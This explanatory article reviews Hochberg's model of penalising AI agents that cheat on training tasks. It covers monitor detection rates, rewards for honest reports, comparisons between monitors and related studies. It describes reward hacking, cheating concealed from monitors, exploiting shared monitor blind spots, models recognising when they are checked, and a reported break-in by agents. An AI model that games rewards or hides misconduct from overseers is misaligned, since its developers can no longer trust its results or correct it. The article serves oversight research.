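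Repairing the flaws in training tasks that make cheating profitable resembles using penalties to strip offenders of their profits, except that the developer prevents the profit instead of trying to recover it afterwards. The developer can repair only the flaws it has found, and if it relies on a monitor to find them, it will miss those behind cheating that the monitor doesn't detect. Hochberg therefore recommends auditing training tasks for flaws as well as responding to the monitor's alarms. In his model, cheating also disappears slowly after a repair, because the agent loses only 0.01 points for a wasted attempt.

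Removing impossible tasks could matter a great deal. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

### Paying for honest reports

The developer won't know that some tasks are impossible, so Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that it can't complete a task. If the developer withholds the point for detected cheating but adds no fine, concealed cheating on an unsolvable task earns 0.87 points on average, so a report has to earn more than that to be the better choice. A fine lowers the reward needed. If detected cheating loses the agent five points in total, a report needs to earn only a little over 0.47 points.

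Rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible gives it a reason to report solvable tasks too. If a report earns one point and the developer never checks, a false report earns more than honest work, which earns 0.95. The developer can remove this incentive by checking a random share of reports and giving no points for the false ones. If the agent knows which tasks it can solve, checking slightly more than 5% of reports is enough, because a false report then earns less than 0.95 on average.

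The right amount of checking is harder to find when the agent is unsure whether a task is solvable. If the developer checks 20% of reports, the agent works honestly when it thinks the chance that a task is unsolvable is below about 8%, and reports the task when it thinks the chance is above 35%. In between, it cheats and conceals it, because it might lose the payment if someone checks its report. Checking about 14% of reports removes the concealed cheating in this example, but the agent then reports every task that it thinks has more than an 8% chance of being unsolvable, including many it could have solved. Checking even fewer reports would make it give up on more tasks. The ideal share of reports to check depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating, which is the same unknown probability that made the fine hard to set.

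The order in which the developer introduces the reward for reporting and the penalty can also matter. In one set of Hochberg's simulations, a single small network handled both solvable and unsolvable tasks. When he introduced the reward together with the penalty, concealed cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs. When he rewarded reports from the start, the agent ended up reporting unsolvable tasks in 98 of 100. Training on solvable tasks, where reports are false, may have made the network less likely to report at all.

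OpenAI is adopting a version of this idea. Hochberg says OpenAI's expanded grading programs will also give credit to a model that recognises a faulty task, asks what the task means or stops without causing harm.

### Comparing two monitors

Fewer alarms after a penalty is introduced can mean that the model has stopped cheating or that the monitor no longer detects it. In Hochberg's example, where 30% of tasks are unsolvable, the monitor flags 29% of attempts when the penalty begins. The rate eventually falls to 3%, although the model still cheats on every unsolvable task.

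Hochberg proposes running another monitor that the developer doesn't use for training or for choosing which version of a model to release. Suppose this independent monitor detects 60% of concealed cheating and the training monitor detects 10%. With concealed cheating in 30% of attempts, the independent monitor flags 18% of them and the training monitor 3%. In general, the expected difference is

(d′ − d) κ,

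where *d*′ and *d* are the independent and training monitors' detection rates for concealed cheating and *κ* is the share of attempts that contain it. If the cheating has really stopped, *κ* is zero and the monitors should agree.

The comparison doesn't need much data if the independent monitor is good. By Hochberg's exact calculation, a developer who checked 52 attempts would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the example. If the independent monitor caught only 30% of concealed cheating, the developer would need to check 189 attempts for the same chance. These figures assume that the two monitors detect open cheating equally often and have the same rate of false alarms. If the independent monitor has a higher rate of false alarms, it will flag more attempts even when there is no cheating.

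Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence than disagreement. If they share a blind spot, they can agree while the cheating continues, just as two inspectors who both work by day will miss the same discharges at night. A model that recognises when it is being checked could also defeat the comparison. Hochberg would therefore have the monitors use different evidence. Disagreement doesn't prove that the penalty caused the concealment, since a model can conceal its cheating for other reasons.

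Developers can also combine several monitors to decide on the penalty. Three monitors that each independently catch 10% of concealed cheating catch 27% together. In the example, this lowers the total loss needed to stop concealed cheating from 9.7 to 3.6. If half of concealed cheating is invisible to all the monitors, adding more can never raise the detection rate above 50%, so the required loss would be at least 1.9. An agent that learned to cheat only in the invisible ways would face no penalty.

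### Evidence that penalties work

Training a model against a monitor has produced hidden misconduct in several experiments, but penalties have also reduced misconduct. According to Hochberg's summary of one study, Baker and colleagues penalised a model when another model caught it cheating on coding tasks. After limited training, the penalised model was more capable and better aligned with its developers' intentions than one trained without the penalty. Cundy and Gleave found that models that lost reward when a lie detector flagged them answered honestly if the detector was accurate enough.

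Hochberg also reanalysed published results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models to write code. The models earned a reward for passing one visible test, while the researchers held back further tests. A detector scored the models' internal activity for signs of deception, and the researchers subtracted a penalty based on that score from the reward. Hochberg measured the gap between the share of programs that passed the visible test and the share that passed every test. The table shows the number of training runs in which this gap exceeded 30 percentage points.

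| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a large gap | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

When the gap shrank under a stronger penalty, the models nearly always wrote more programs that worked, rather than just getting worse at the visible test. Hochberg compared runs that differed only in the strength of the penalty. In 58 of these comparisons, the gap was at least five points smaller under the stronger penalty, and in 56 of those 58, the share of programs passing every test was higher.

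These results are good evidence that increasing a penalty can improve behaviour, but they don't test the multiplier principle. The researchers based the penalty on a continuous score and applied it throughout training, so it was more like a frequent small penalty than a rare large one. A large gap also doesn't prove deliberate cheating, because an honest programmer can write code that passes one test and fails another. Regularisation, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, also influenced the outcome. All 54 penalised runs with the strongest regularisation had gaps below ten points, whatever the penalty.

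The detector's scores were a poor indicator of which runs had gone well. Hochberg examined 266 penalised runs. Of these, 119 ended with a low deception score, but 75 of those had a gap of more than ten points. He then also required a low score from the same detector when the original model processed the new model's programs. That left 67 runs, and 33 of them still had gaps above ten points. A developer that judged its penalty by these scores alone would have approved many models that failed the hidden tests.

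A 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, gives a clearer example of success. The researchers had models learn to cheat in coding environments, and the cheating led to wider misconduct. According to Hochberg's summary, penalising the cheating during training with an automatic classifier prevented both. The cheats were easy to detect, so a modest penalty would also have been enough under the multiplier formula. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, by contrast, the models behaved well in conversations but remained misaligned when working as agents.

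None of the experiments Hochberg reviews measured all the detection probabilities and costs in his model. Their results are consistent with the model's prediction that penalties work when the monitor catches most forms of cheating, but they can't show whether a real developer would need a total loss closer to 1.1 or 9.7.

### OpenAI's decision to leave rewards unchanged

OpenAI does not penalise what its misalignment monitors find. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a monitoring system designed to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. It has several layers, including detectors that read a model's internal activity and AI agents that investigate suspicious behaviour. Hochberg reports that flagged attempts keep their rewards and remain in training. OpenAI's stated reason is that changing the rewards could select for concealed cheating.

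The policy keeps the monitors informative, but it doesn't discourage misconduct. In Hochberg's example, a detected cheat that keeps its reward earns 0.99, more than honest work, so cheating would keep spreading openly. OpenAI therefore has to remove the reward another way, such as by repairing the task or improving its grading program. Its expanded graders will score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. If they lower the reward when they detect misconduct, they will impose the kind of penalty that Hochberg models, even though the misalignment monitors won't.

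Keeping the graders and monitors separate lets the monitors check the graders independently, but the separation is hard to maintain completely. If staff use the monitors' findings to decide which tasks to repair or which version of a model to release, the kind of misconduct that the monitors miss will be the most likely to survive. This effect should be weaker than when every alarm directly changes a reward, but it may grow over many rounds of repairs.

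### Training the monitor as well

Hochberg's monitors have fixed detection rates. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Becker's theory of crime but lets the monitor learn too. In its model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. The solver gains an extra benefit from misconduct, such as giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor earns a reward for catching misconduct and loses some reward for each audit and each false alarm.

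This is another version of the inspection game, in which larger fines led to fewer inspections. If the solver's extra gain from misconduct is *Ω* and its loss when an audit catches it is *D*, the two sides balance when

audit rate = Ω / D,
honest rate = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

As in the earlier version, a larger loss reduces auditing without making the solver more honest, while a smaller deduction for each audit makes it more honest. This version also deducts points from the auditor for false alarms. If a catch earns the auditor ten points and each audit deducts one, raising the false-alarm deduction from two points to five lowers the honest rate from 75% to 60%, because the auditor needs to expect more misconduct before checking is worthwhile.

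Agarwal and colleagues point out that training may not settle at this balance, so they adjust the rewards as it proceeds. In their main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter language model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another model looked for bugs. A control program chose one of eight sets of rewards and penalties, trained both models for a while, tested them on new problems and used the results to choose again.

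At the start, 61.9% of the solver's responses were incorrect programs. Adjustable rewards reduced this to 28.6%, while fixed rewards left it at around 60%. The error rate with adjustable rewards was 52% lower than with the best alternative. On a separate set of 400 coding problems, the solver gave a wrong program 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained on simple right-or-wrong rewards.

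The solver improved on the 400 problems partly by answering less often. It solved fewer of them overall than the solver trained with simple rewards, although the programs it wrote were more likely to work. By the researchers' own measure of overall value, it did worse on these problems than the original model. The researchers also trained a solver alone and rewarded it for declining, and it ended up declining almost everything. Hochberg's model predicts a similar result when nobody checks whether the reports are true.

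The experiment used only one training run for each method, and the errors were wrong programs rather than deliberate misconduct. Detection was also easier than usual because the researchers ran every program against a set of correct tests. They therefore knew which programs were wrong even when the auditor missed them, and could set a reward for those cases too. When no test can check a model's work, the developer knows only about the errors the auditor catches.
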